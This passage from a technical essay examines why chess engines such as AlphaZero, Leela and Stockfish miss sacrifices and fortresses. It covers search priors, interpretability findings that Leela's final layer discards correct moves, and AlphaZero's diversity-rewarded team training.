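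Two half-moves later, the network gave the king move to c1 a low prior, and AlphaZero chose a wrong move. A longer search from the start of the puzzle could help only if it visited that king move often enough to find the bishop's retreat.

### How a low prior starves a move

How long can a move wait for its first visit? Suppose a position has two moves. One has a prior of 0.999 and an average value of +0.5. The other has a prior of 0.001 and no visits, so AlphaZero gives it an average of 0. The published AlphaZero constants are $c_{\text{base}} = 19{,}652$ and $c_{\text{init}} = 1.25$. After $N$ visits, all to the first move, the two PUCT scores are

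$$0.5 + C \cdot 0.999 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 + C \cdot 0.001 \cdot \sqrt{N}$$

At $N = 44{,}300$, the square root is 210.5 and

$$C = \log\left(\frac{63{,}953}{19{,}652}\right) + 1.25 = 2.43$$

Both scores then come to about 0.5115, so the neglected move gets its first visit after roughly 44,300 simulations. Without the first move's own small bonus, it would take about 43,000. The slow growth of $C$ matters more, since the first visit would take around 162,000 simulations if $C$ stayed at 1.25.

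The wait is very sensitive to the prior:

| Prior of the neglected move | Simulations before its first visit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,600 |
| 0.001 | 44,300 |
| 0.0001 | 960,000 |

One visit doesn't help much either. If the move with a prior of 0.001 keeps returning 0, it has ten visits after a million simulations and about 195 after 100 million, so 100 times as many simulations give it only about 20 times as many visits. Ten visits may be enough to find a mate in two, but they won't be enough to find a sacrifice whose benefit appears eight moves later.

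These counts also refer to visits to the position where the key move is available, which is often deep in the tree. If that position receives 1% of all simulations, reaching the required number of visits takes 4.4 million simulations at the root.

Alexei Shirov's bishop move against Veselin Topalov in 1998, another Challenge puzzle, is the sort of move that could suffer from this:

`8/8/4kpp1/3p1b2/p6P/2B5/6P1/6K1 b - - 0 1`

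Black wins by putting the bishop on h3, where a pawn can take it. This clears f5 for the black king and gains a move by attacking the pawn on g2. Leaving a bishop where a pawn can take it is nearly always a blunder, so it makes sense for a policy network to give such moves tiny priors.

The wait also grows with the rival move's average value. If that average is +0.9 instead of +0.5, a move with a prior of 0.001 waits about 92,500 simulations for its first visit. An engine playing Petrosian's side against Hazai would have a very high average for capturing the offered queen. A slow king march with a low prior would then go unvisited for a long time, even if it were a surer way to win.

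In a position that looks lost, AlphaZero's rule has the opposite effect. If the first move averages −0.5, an unvisited move at 0 already has a higher value, and the search tries it almost at once. AlphaZero therefore tries every move early when it is defending, although it may not search each one for long.

Leela's developers, as Klein mentions, didn't copy AlphaZero in every detail. Leela starts an unvisited move at the position's current average value, minus a reduction that grows as the search covers more of the total prior. If the average is +0.5 and the reduction is one third, the neglected move starts at 0.17, and with AlphaZero's other constants its first visit comes after about 27,000 simulations. If the average is −0.5, the move starts at −0.83 and the wait is the same. Compared with AlphaZero's rule, this shortens the wait when the engine evaluates its position as winning and lengthens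 it when the engine evaluates its position as losing. A player who sacrifices material to build a fortress is usually in the second situation.

### Leela on altered fortresses

Grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson found both problems, unexplored moves and wrong values, when he tested Leela in *Chess Fortresses, a Causal Test for State of the Art Symbolic [Neuro] Architectures* (2021). He collected fortresses and made new versions by adding or removing pieces. This is a sensible test of whether an engine's evaluation depends on what makes a fortress hold. Adding a bishop that can't attack anything should not change the evaluation, while removing a key defender should change it completely.

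Steingrimsson gave several Leela networks a million simulations per position. According to Zahavy and colleagues, even the best network didn't solve all the fortresses. In many of the failures, the search hadn't explored the right move enough. In other positions Leela chose the right move but misjudged the result, as engines defending Penrose's 2017 position do. One of the positions that Zahavy's team took from his work gives an idea of how hard the right move can be to find:

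`7k/4p3/5p2/1p1p1p2/1PpP1PpB/1pP3P1/7P/6NK w - - 0 1`

White gives up the bishop for the pawn on f6, pushes the h-pawn two squares and lets Black make a queen. White's king then goes to f2 and the knight to e2, where they hold the position against the queen, with six pawns each. As with Rudolph's wall of pawns, an engine that scores this ending as lost has no reason to keep searching the bishop sacrifice.

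Steingrimsson's results improved when he considered the engine's top few moves instead of only the first, and when he guided it through the stages of the solution. This supports his view that Leela needed more exploration. But the test was generous, because an engine allowed several moves is more likely to include the right one, and guiding it from stage to stage requires someone who already knows the solution. Neither change would correct an evaluation that is wrong throughout the fortress. Steingrimsson suggested training engines with different skills as the next step.

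### Plaskett's puzzle

Search is easier when the line ends in mate, because the final position needs no evaluation. Zahavy and colleagues mention a well-known case from the 2004 world championship match. Vladimir Kramnik's engine had evaluated a line he was preparing as winning. Given more time, an engine found that Peter Leko's mating attack would arrive before Kramnik's passed pawn could win the game. Leko won, and today's engines find the attack quickly.

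Gijs van Breukelen composed a much harder example in 1970. It became famous in 1987, when the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal solved it, during a walk in the park. The original has a flaw that lets Black escape the mate, although White still wins. Moving one black knight from g5 to h8 corrects it:

`7n/3P3k/n2K3p/2p5/1b4N1/2p1p1P1/8/3B4 w - - 0 1`

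White begins with knight checks on f6 and h5, then gives a bishop check on c2 that lets Black's king take the knight. White promotes a pawn to a queen but loses the queen to a knight fork, and has only a king, a bishop and one pawn left. But the white king has reached f5 and Black's king is stuck on h5, so a bishop check is mate unless Black can block it or capture the bishop. Black delays mate by promoting two pawns to knights.

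Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle five times each to Stockfish 14 and a Leela network of the time. In the original version, Stockfish's five best moves at depth 30 didn't include the winning knight check, and its top score was −3.62 pawns. At depth 39 the check came first, at +5.44. In the corrected version, Stockfish found the forced mate at a nominal depth of 40, after about 1.9 billion positions, although the mate is only 29 single moves long. Maharaj and colleagues think the delay came from the bishop check on c2. Stockfish searches unpromising moves to a reduced depth, and this one gives away a knight when White is already behind.

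In a single run for the 2021 preprint by Maharaj, Polson and Turk, the engine took a little over 24 minutes to find the mate on an ordinary 2.8 GHz processor.

Leela didn't find the mate in 60 million positions. It spent 92.35% of them on a different first move, in which the knight takes the pawn on e3, and only 0.36%, or about 216,000, on the winning check. (The preprint has 7.4% for the check. That is also the move's prior, so the figure was probably a slip.)

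| | Knight takes pawn | Winning check |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 15.75% | 7.40% |
| Share of the search | 92.35% | 0.36% |
| Estimated chance of winning | 3.01% | 4.86% |
| Predicted moves left in the game | 95.9 | 63.7 |

The priors can't be the main reason for the uneven search, though Maharaj and colleagues attribute it partly to them. One prior is about twice the other, but the capture got more than 250 times as many visits. By the end, the check also had the better average and, because it had so few visits, a much larger exploration bonus. The PUCT rule on its own would therefore have sent the next simulations to the check.

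Their other explanation fits better. This version of Leela had an extra output that predicted how long the game would last. Once every move looked lost, Leela favored the one that would delay defeat the longest. That is often good practical play, since the opponent may still make a mistake, but here it kept the search away from a forced win.

When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move, a check, for Leela, it found the mate after searching about 5.5 million positions. Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same point. Leela's network was therefore good enough to guide a search through the sacrifices, and Leela had failed because of how its search divided its effort at the start. If the check had kept its 0.36% share, Leela would have had to search roughly 1.5 billion positions in total to spend 5.5 million on that move.

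The raw position counts are a misleading comparison of the two searches, since Leela does far more work on each position. Maharaj and colleagues estimated the difference from a final between the two engines in March 2021, in which Stockfish searched about 1,084 positions for each of Leela's. By that measure, Leela had 34 times as much computing power on the puzzle as Stockfish. The comparison covers only one puzzle and one network, from before Leela's switch to transformers, and Maharaj and colleagues say it needs a larger set of studies.

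### What a larger budget buys

Zahavy and colleagues come closest to such a comparison in their appendix, which reports results for four engines on five sets of puzzles: the Penrose set, the Challenge set, 1,088 positions that test strategic judgement, 560 hard Lichess puzzles and a collection called Hard Talkchess. Stockfish and Crystal ran on 16 threads, with two minutes per move in the short test and 20 minutes in the long one. AlphaZero had one million simulations in the short test and 100 million in the long one, the most that would fit in memory.

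Each cell gives the percentage solved with the short budget and then with the long one.

| Set | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | Crystal 4.1 | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 30.4 → 32.2 | 42.3 → 56.6 | 54.5 → 58.5 | 40.9 → 45.3 |
| Challenge | 34.7 → 46.7 | 46.7 → 51.3 | 51.8 → 53.3 | 28.9 → 30.0 |
| Hard Talkchess | 56.7 → 73.9 | 79.6 → 87.6 | 81.5 → 87.6 | 32.4 → 66.0 |
| Lichess | 97.6 → 99.7 | 99.0 → 99.9 | 98.4 → 99.9 | 85.5 → 93.7 |
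| Strategic test | 97.0 → 97.4 | 98.3 → 99.5 | 98.4 → 99.2 | 96.0 → 97.0 |

Zahavy and colleagues call the engines' search times equivalent to AlphaZero's. The match can't be exact in both tests, because the engines' time grows tenfold from one test to the other while AlphaZero's simulations grow a hundredfold. Comparisons within a row are therefore rough.

Zahavy's team picked only Lichess puzzles that Stockfish 15 had failed to solve with a search of 10,000 positions. When Stockfish could search for up to two minutes per move, it solved 99% of them. The test favors Stockfish because Lichess had used it to check the solutions, but the improvement from none to nearly all is far too large for that to matter much.

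AlphaZero doubled its score on Hard Talkchess with the larger budget. On the Penrose set it went from 40.88% to 45.28%, or a little over two more positions out of 53. On the Challenge set it gained about a sixth of a puzzle on average, which is well within the variation between runs. (Measured from the paper's other starting score on the Penrose set, 3.64%, the gain there would be more than 40 points.)

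Even the small gain may not be due to search alone, because the paper is inconsistent about which version of AlphaZero played in the short test. The captions give the same full training setup for both search budgets, but the main text attributes the one-million-simulation results to the weaker, scaled-down setup. The main text is probably right, since most of the team gains it reports for the scaled-down setup are close to those in the short-test chart. If so, AlphaZero's two scores come from different networks, and some of the improvement in every row, including the doubling on Hard Talkchess, comes from better training.

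Stockfish and Crystal don't have this problem, because each is the same program in both tests. Their results only partly fit the fortress argument. Stockfish 8 gained only one Penrose position from ten times as much search, as expected if search returns the same wrong score at every depth. But Stockfish 15 gained between seven and eight, more in percentage terms than on any other set.

One possible reason is that many of the Penrose positions leave the attacker few free pieces, so a longer search can cover more of their arrangements. But that wouldn't explain why Stockfish 8 hardly improved. Zahavy and colleagues also don't list which positions each engine solved.

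## Correct moves found inside the network and then discarded

In some puzzles, Leela's network favours the right move partway through its calculation and then drops it before the output. A low prior can keep the search away from a sacrifice for thousands of simulations, but it therefore doesn't prove that the network never found the move. This matters for repair, because a network that finds the move and then discards it needs a different remedy from one that never finds it.

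### Future moves in a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined a 15-layer Leela transformer playing without search. They took 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong. About 22,500 remained, and in most of them the first move is hard to choose without considering later ones. They counted each player's move separately, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

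For each puzzle, the researchers altered a detail of the position, such as a single pawn, in a way that changed Leela's preference a lot but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and overwrote its internal activity on one square in one layer with the activity from the altered position. If that square holds information the network relies on, the right move becomes less likely. In layer 10, overwriting the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential of the unrelated squares lowered them by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

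Each layer has 24 attention heads, which control how much information passes between squares. A head has 4,096 links, one for each ordered pair of squares. In L12H12, a head in layer 12, Jenner and colleagues cut the link that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 (a drop of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% to 18%, for example). Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect.

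A simple probe trained to predict the third move's square from the network's activity was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer look-ahead in the same network. The fifth move's square also affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move's square had only a small effect and seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. In 609 puzzles, Leela gave two different first moves roughly equal chances. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as we'd expect if the network compares the two lines. But the effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle, and Cruz couldn't establish whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

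Jenner's main puzzle set contained only puzzles that Leela had solved, so it couldn't show what happens inside the network when Leela fails.

### Reading a move from every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the same network's failures. Each layer updates the network's description of the 64 squares, first with an attention step that passes information between squares, then with a feed-forward step that processes each square separately. Normally only the last layer's description reaches the policy output. To read a policy from an earlier layer, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling those layers apply, and sent the result to the usual output.

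The policy output had only been used on the final layer's output, so the moves it gave for earlier layers could have been meaningless. To check, the researchers had the policies from different layers play each other. Counting layers from 0, the policy was rated 351 before the first layer, 993 after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11 and 1670 after layer 13. The complete network was rated 2268. The early policies are therefore weak, but their play is recognisably chess.

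A puzzle is "forgotten" when the right move has the highest probability after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. One example is a mate in two for Black that begins with a queen sacrifice on f1.

| Policy read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

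The final choice is a quiet queen move that leaves Black nearly five pawns behind.

The complete network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Other figures in the paper imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles, which an earlier layer had solved. No layer had solved the rest.

Sandmann and colleagues then built a larger collection by applying Jenner's difficulty filter to the Lichess database. They kept a failed puzzle only if an intermediate layer had found the first move and the complete network, when given the later positions, assigned each of the solver's remaining moves a probability above 50%. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones that passed the same filter. In all of the forgotten puzzles, the network could therefore find the continuation once the first move had been played, but it got the first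 move wrong.

In the general set, the solution involves a sacrifice in 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones. In the larger collection the share is 87.3%, though the filter probably contributes, since weak networks tend to miss sacrifices. The final output replaces the right move with a quiet one in 68.3% of the collection, but in one puzzle it replaces a queen sacrifice that leads to mate with a queen capture on a7.

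In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy chose. The policy output is computed from the position before the move, where the value output also misses the win, giving an average winning chance of only 21.6%. After the right move, the average rises to 75.6%. An engine can use this higher estimate only if it evaluates the positions after its possible moves, which helps explain why trying every legal move works better than following the policy.

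### Lucky guesses

An intermediate layer can find the right move for a bad reason. In the queen sacrifice above, the policy after layer 0 gives 98% of its probability to four queen captures, one of which happens to be mate in two. A player who captured whenever possible would solve many sacrifice puzzles this way. The definition of a forgotten puzzle also gives the network many chances to be right by luck, because the correct move only has to appear in one of the earlier readings.

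Two kinds of evidence suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation. First, the right move is often still the top choice very late in the network. This is the case after layer 13 in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, and after the last attention step in 63.4%. In those 63.4%, the final feed-forward step alone changes the choice.

The network also shows signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the overwriting test on 5,597 of them and found that overwriting the third move's square had an unusually large effect in 85.9%. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

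The presence of look-ahead doesn't prove that the intermediate layer relied on it. A further test used 2,068 puzzles that showed look-ahead and had the right move ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the same link in L12H12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for cutting the most active other link in the head and 9.8% for cutting all the other links. Also cutting the corresponding link in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Both of these figures are lower bounds on reliance, because the information may have other routes, but the test directly shows a dependence on look-ahead in fewer than half of the puzzles.

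### Measuring and reversing caution

The replacement moves suggest that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, which score features such as king safety and threats. For each legal move $m$, they calculated how much it changes a term $c$, then averaged over the policy read from layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

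If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, the layer's score is $0.7 \cdot 20 - 0.3 \cdot 10 = 11$.

They applied this to 10,000 positions from games between engines. Early and middle layers mostly favoured moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the policy gave more weight to moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Caution may well be correct in these ordinary positions, so the trend alone doesn't show that caution causes the failures.

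For a causal test, they changed the network's activity while it was solving puzzles. They first calculated which direction of change in a layer's activity would most increase a term's score in the final policy. They then added a push along that direction, or against it, to all 64 squares:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{h}\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the activity on a square, $\bar{h}$ its average size in that layer, $\hat{v}$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. They calculated the directions from ordinary games. For each of 200 random splits of the general puzzle set, they chose the strength on one half and measured the result on the other.

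Sandmann and colleagues got the best result by weakening the network's response to the opponent's threats at layer 13. This raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, while changes in random directions helped much less. With a fixed strength of −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles in the general set that it had failed before, and failed 129 that it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection, excluding the few also in the general set.

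This is good evidence that the late preference for safety suppresses many solutions, but the intervention is imprecise. At a strength of −0.5, the push is half as large as the layer's average activity. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the intervention does more than preserve moves the network had already found.

The push might simply favour captures and checks, which would help with almost any puzzle. The right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that Stockfish terms that better separated such moves from others tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of their four safety terms gained clearly more than this relationship predicts, so favouring forcing moves seems to explain part of the improvement but not all.

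Steering at layer 2 gave a solve rate almost as high, 92.1%, but broke 186 puzzles instead of 129. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, about three quarters of the gain appeared only in the last layer. The steering had mostly weakened the final rejection of the solution and had hardly strengthened the solution in the middle layers.

These findings don't show that a network that sacrificed more often would play better. Sacrifices work far more often in puzzles than in games, and Miłosz and colleagues found that training Leela only on puzzles made it weaker overall.

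### What the training search would have chosen

The policy learns from the search's visit counts, so rejecting these sacrifices may have been correct by the standard of the network's training. If the search also avoided them, the problem would be the training target. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running a self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training games.

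The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. It typically stopped after about 860 visits. If these positions had occurred in training, the training target would have put almost all its weight on the correct move. The actual training data came from searches guided by an earlier network, so the exact percentage could have been different, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

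The policy's training loss falls as its output gets closer to the search's, which helps explain why the network keeps a last layer that discards these moves.

| | Loss after layer 13 | Loss after layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 1.716 | 2.223 |
| Solved puzzles | 1.026 | 0.523 |

The last layer raises the loss by about 0.51 on a forgotten puzzle and lowers it by about 0.50 on a solved one. Since there are nearly three times as many solved puzzles, the average loss over both sets falls from 1.21 to 0.98, so the last layer helps overall even on these hard puzzles. It probably helps much more in ordinary games, where a move that gives away a queen is nearly always a blunder.

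The most plausible explanation is therefore a bias against sacrifices carried over from ordinary games. Training adjusts one set of weights to perform well on average, and this bias usually helps. A perfect network would make an exception whenever its look-ahead found a forced win, but such exceptions, like fortresses, are probably too rare in self-play to affect training much.

### What search recovers, and at what cost

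Sandmann and colleagues also ran the full engine on the same puzzles with its normal settings, comparing the usual network with a version that took its priors from layer 13 but left the value output unchanged. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the right first move. Budgets are in nodes. With a single node, the engine plays the move to which the policy gives the highest probability.

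| Nodes | Forgotten, usual priors | Forgotten, layer 13 priors | Solved, layer 13 priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

With its usual priors, the engine played the right move in practically all the solved puzzles at every budget.

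With search, Leela quickly solves most forgotten puzzles. The usual engine needs 32 nodes to do slightly better than the layer 13 version with 8, so the last layer roughly triples or quadruples the number of nodes needed at that level. By 2,048 nodes, the difference has almost disappeared. A full engine normally searches far more than that, so forgotten puzzles mainly matter when Leela plays with little or no search.

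Without search, the layer 13 policy is about 600 Elo weaker than the complete network, which is a reason not to use its priors all the time. With eight nodes, the layer 13 priors do find more right moves over the two sets combined, about 92% against 88%, but the comparison favours them because the forgotten set contains only puzzles that an earlier layer had solved.

The recovery is quick partly because the final output still gives the right move a substantial prior. The median in the forgotten puzzles is 15.9%, whereas moves that get almost no visits for tens of thousands of simulations have priors around 0.1%. The value output also usually rates the position after the right move as winning, so the move scores well on its first visit and the search is more likely to return to it.

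The search fails to find the right move when the network's value output is wrong. The training search missed the right move in 49 forgotten puzzles. In most of them, the value output rated the position after the solution as losing, so the search gave the move few visits, even though Stockfish confirmed that it wins.

### Other networks, and fortresses

Forgotten puzzles also turned up in four other Leela networks of different sizes and generations, so they aren't peculiar to one training run. But Sandmann and colleagues did the steering and link-cutting on only one network, which stronger ones have since replaced, and nobody has shown that the same preference causes the failures in the others. Stockfish's terms also only approximate caution. People wrote them by hand, and they score the position after one move, so they may not correspond to anything the network represents. How the last layer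 turns caution into a lower prior is still unknown.

The study includes only puzzles with a clearly winning first move, so it excludes fortresses. A similar tendency could well suppress the sacrifices that build fortresses, such as White's rook offer in Hasek's game, because they also give up material. Search would be much less likely to recover such a move, because the value output may still indicate a loss after it, as in most of those 49 puzzles.

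The engines already play a drawing move in Penrose's 2017 position, so their error is in the value they assign to the position, not in discarding a correct move. Sandmann and colleagues read only the policy from the intermediate layers, so one of those layers may still evaluate a fortress correctly before a later layer overrides it.

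## How a team of differently playing agents is trained

AlphaZero learned to evaluate locked boards when its training games started from puzzles, but this hardly helped it with a new family of boards. Zahavy and colleagues also tried to widen the engine's experience without choosing positions for it. They trained a team of AlphaZero players, called AZdb, and rewarded all but one for playing differently from their teammates.

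A single AlphaZero settles on one good way to play and learns little about equally good alternatives. AZdb uses a team of players, which can reach the positions a single AlphaZero misses in two ways: another player may choose a different move, or an opponent may steer the game there.

Neither way leads to positions that only bad play can produce, and Penrose's 2017 board, with two pawns promoted to bishops, is almost certainly one of those. No player in the team will have met such a board, but players that trained on different games may generalise differently, so one of them may get it right where the others fail. The computer scientist Allison Liemhetcharat similarly says in Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* that with more agents, a puzzle is more likely to fall within the range on which at least one of them trained.

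After testing Leela on altered fortresses, Steingrimsson had already suggested training agents with different skills. The simplest way to get such agents is to train AlphaZero several times from different random weights. These copies develop different preferences, for example in the Ruy Lopez opening. But training ten copies takes ten times as much computation as training one, while training AZdb takes about as much as training a single AlphaZero.

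### One network for ten players

AZdb's players all share one network, although Quanta Magazine describes them as systems that trained independently. AlphaZero's input is a stack of 8×8 grids that describe the position. AZdb adds one grid per player, filled with ones for the player currently using the network and with zeros for the rest. The same weights can then give ten different sets of priors and values for the same board.

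The full version has ten players and takes about a week to train, while the scaled-down version has five. In both, the whole team plays as many games as an ordinary AlphaZero would, so each player in the full version gets only about a tenth of the usual experience of its own. The players make up for this by sharing layers, which learn from every player's games. But if the shared layers miss something about a locked board, that could mislead the whole team, which is less of a risk with separately trained copies.

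### A reward for unusual piece placement

The extra grids only allow the players to differ. To make them do so, the program keeps a running average of each player's positions, which records how often each kind of piece stands on each square and how long the player keeps the right to castle. It leaves out the half-move clock and the side to move. It then finds the teammate with the most similar average and gives the player this reward for a move:

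$$r_d = \left(1 - \left(\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}\right)^3\right)\,\phi \cdot \left(\psi^i - \psi^j\right)$$

Here $\phi$ describes the board after the move, $\psi^i$ is the player's own average, $\psi^j$ is the nearest teammate's average, $\ell$ is the distance between the two averages, and $\ell_0$ is a target distance the designers set.

The product on the right measures how much more typical the board is of this player than of the teammate by adding up a contribution from each piece. If the player has a bishop on g2 in 30% of its positions and the teammate in 10%, a bishop on g2 contributes +0.20. If the player has a pawn on e4 in 35% of its positions and the teammate in 45%, a pawn on e4 contributes −0.10. A board with both comes to +0.10 if the other pieces don't differ in frequency between the two.

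The factor in front determines whether the player should become more or less distinctive. The overall strength of the push is this factor times the distance, because the piece-by-piece differences also grow as the averages move apart.

| Distance $\ell$ | Factor | Overall push |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,\ell_0$ | 0.875 | $0.44\,\ell_0$ apart |
| $\ell_0$ | 0 | None |
| $1.5\,\ell_0$ | −2.375 | $3.56\,\ell_0$ together |

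At half the target distance, the player earns an extra reward for boards typical of itself. At the target distance this reward falls to zero, leaving only the reward for winning. At one and a half times the target it becomes a penalty, so the same bishop on g2 now lowers the player's total reward. This penalty is about eight times as large as the reward at half the distance. Two players with identical averages would get no extra reward, so the method works by enlarging small differences that arise by chance.

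Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues introduced the formula in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), modelling it on the forces that keep atoms in a crystal at equal distances. They used it on simulated walking robots. When one team of policies was rewarded only for keeping the robot's body high, its members learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, or with the legs spread. When the researchers changed the robot or its surroundings, they tried each of ten policies in the new conditions and kept the best. After large changes, the best policy did 1.5 to 2 times as well as a single policy trained only on the task.

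In DOMiNO, the first policy gets no diversity reward because its score shows what is achievable. The program then adjusts the other policies' rewards to keep each of their scores above a set fraction of that score, such as 90%. AZdb also trains its first member, player 0, only to win. But the other players have fixed weights for winning and for being different, so player 0's results don't set a minimum for them. Player 0 serves mainly as a baseline because it is usually the strongest member, and choosing among the ten players is worthwhile only if it gives better results than always using player 0.

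Fixed weights are harder to set. In the robot experiments, a small change in the weights could turn a diverse team with little skill into a skilled team with little diversity. But that test used a reward that only pushed policies apart. AZdb's target distance should make the problem milder, because a player gains nothing by moving beyond that distance.

A more serious limitation for fortresses is that the program compares averages, which don't record which pieces stand on the board together. One player might have a white pawn on e4 and a black pawn on e5 in half its positions and neither in the rest, while another always has exactly one of the two, each half the time. Their averages are the same, so the reward doesn't distinguish them, even though only the first ever has the pawns blocking each other. The reward can still lead to more locked boards, but only by accident.

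### How the reward changes a player's moves

Every player except player 0 tries to maximise a mixture of two rewards:

$$r = \lambda\, r_e + (1-\lambda)\, r_d$$

The first, $r_e$, is the result of the game, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For player 0, $\lambda$ is 1.

AZdb's network has a third output, $v_d$, because the diversity reward comes with each move, whereas the result comes only at the end of a game. This output estimates how much diversity reward is still to come. Its training target is the sum of the rewards for the player's next several moves plus the network's own estimate of the rewards after that. The opponent's moves don't count, so a player isn't rewarded for unusual positions that its opponent created. The ordinary value output is still trained on the results of games, as in AlphaZero.

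During search, the program replaces AlphaZero's value $v$ at each leaf with $\lambda v + (1-\lambda)v_d$, where $v_d$ is the expected diversity reward, then adds the diversity rewards collected on the way there. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the rewards on the way are zero. If one move leads to a leaf with $v = 0.30$ and $v_d = 0$, its total is 0.27. If another leads to a leaf with $v = 0.25$ and $v_d = 0.6$, its total is 0.285. Player 0 would prefer the first move, while a teammate with these estimates would prefer the second despite its slightly lower $v$.

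The search then gives more visits to the second move, and the policy learns from those visits. A player's habits therefore gradually become part of its priors, which could help with sacrifices to which one player's policy gives too little probability. Because of the mixture, the searched value of players 1 to 9 also no longer estimates only the result, unless the diversity terms are switched off after training.

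### Who plays whom

The second source of variety is the opponent. For each training game, the program picks a player and a colour at random, then picks an opponent according to a matchmaking scheme. Zahavy and colleagues compared six:

- In self-play, each player meets only itself.
- In uniform matching, it can meet any member of the team with equal probability.
- In fictitious play, the players have a fixed order, and each meets itself and those before it equally often.
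- PSRO-Nash uses the same order but favours opponents in the mixture that is hardest to beat. Player 0 comes first, so it only plays itself.
- PSRO-Rectified restricts this to opponents that the player beats or draws with, so that it builds on its strengths.
- PSRO-Cycle arranges all but the last player in a ring, each training against the next, while the last faces a mixture of the whole team.

PSRO stands for policy-space response oracles, an established method of training players against a growing group of opponents. In an illustration of PSRO-Nash with four players, the fourth plays 60% of its games against itself, 20% against the third and 10% against each of the first two.

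When a pairing sets one player to exploit another's weaknesses, the network trains only on the exploiting player's positions, because learning from both sides would largely cancel the effect. Some teams also had to predict the opponent's replies with their own policy and values, since a real opponent wouldn't reveal which member of the team it was.

The researchers trained 24 scaled-down teams, using each of the six schemes with and without the diversity reward, and with and without hiding the opponent's identity. No scheme was clearly better on the puzzles. A scheme that did well in one setting often did worse in another, so they used PSRO in their other experiments and called the choice arbitrary.

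Their explanation is that chess is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C. Elaborate matchmaking is most useful in games like rock-paper-scissors, where a player that trains against only one opponent can become helpless against another. But chess isn't perfectly transitive, and sometimes C beats A. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for such cycles in over a billion online games between people. The cycles were most common at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and rarer towards both ends of the scale. This supports the explanation for engines as strong as AlphaZero, if they resemble strong human players in this respect. However, Sanjaya and colleagues concluded from a simplified simulation of training that large and varied groups of opponents are essential for training chess programs.

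Another possible reason is that the opponents weren't different enough. In *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), chess agents developed by simulated evolution lost their variety within 7 to 13 generations when they faced opponents built on the same model. Against an engine trained on other data, the same design produced one agent that opened with a knight and played short games, and another that opened with the c-pawn and played long ones. All six AZdb schemes choose opponents from a team that shares one network, so none of them tests an outside opponent.

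### How differently the players play

The players differ slightly, and most of the differences would look familiar to a chess player. Player 3 castles later than the others and occasionally does so on the queen's side. Player 2, as White, has its king on g1, where kingside castling puts it, for more of the game than the others. It also sometimes puts a rook on the third rank, which is unusual for the team. Most players push their d- and e-pawns to take the centre, but Player 5 prefers to move the g-pawn one square and develop a bishop behind it on g2.

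Other habits barely vary. Queens stay on the board for 48% to 52% of the game, a difference of less than three moves in an average-length game. None of these descriptions covers locked pawn chains or fortresses, so we can't tell from them whether any player met more of these in training.

Zahavy and colleagues also counted how many different moves the team chose in 3,233 standard opening positions.

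| Simulations per move | Different moves per position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 2.45 |
| 100,000 | 1.65 |

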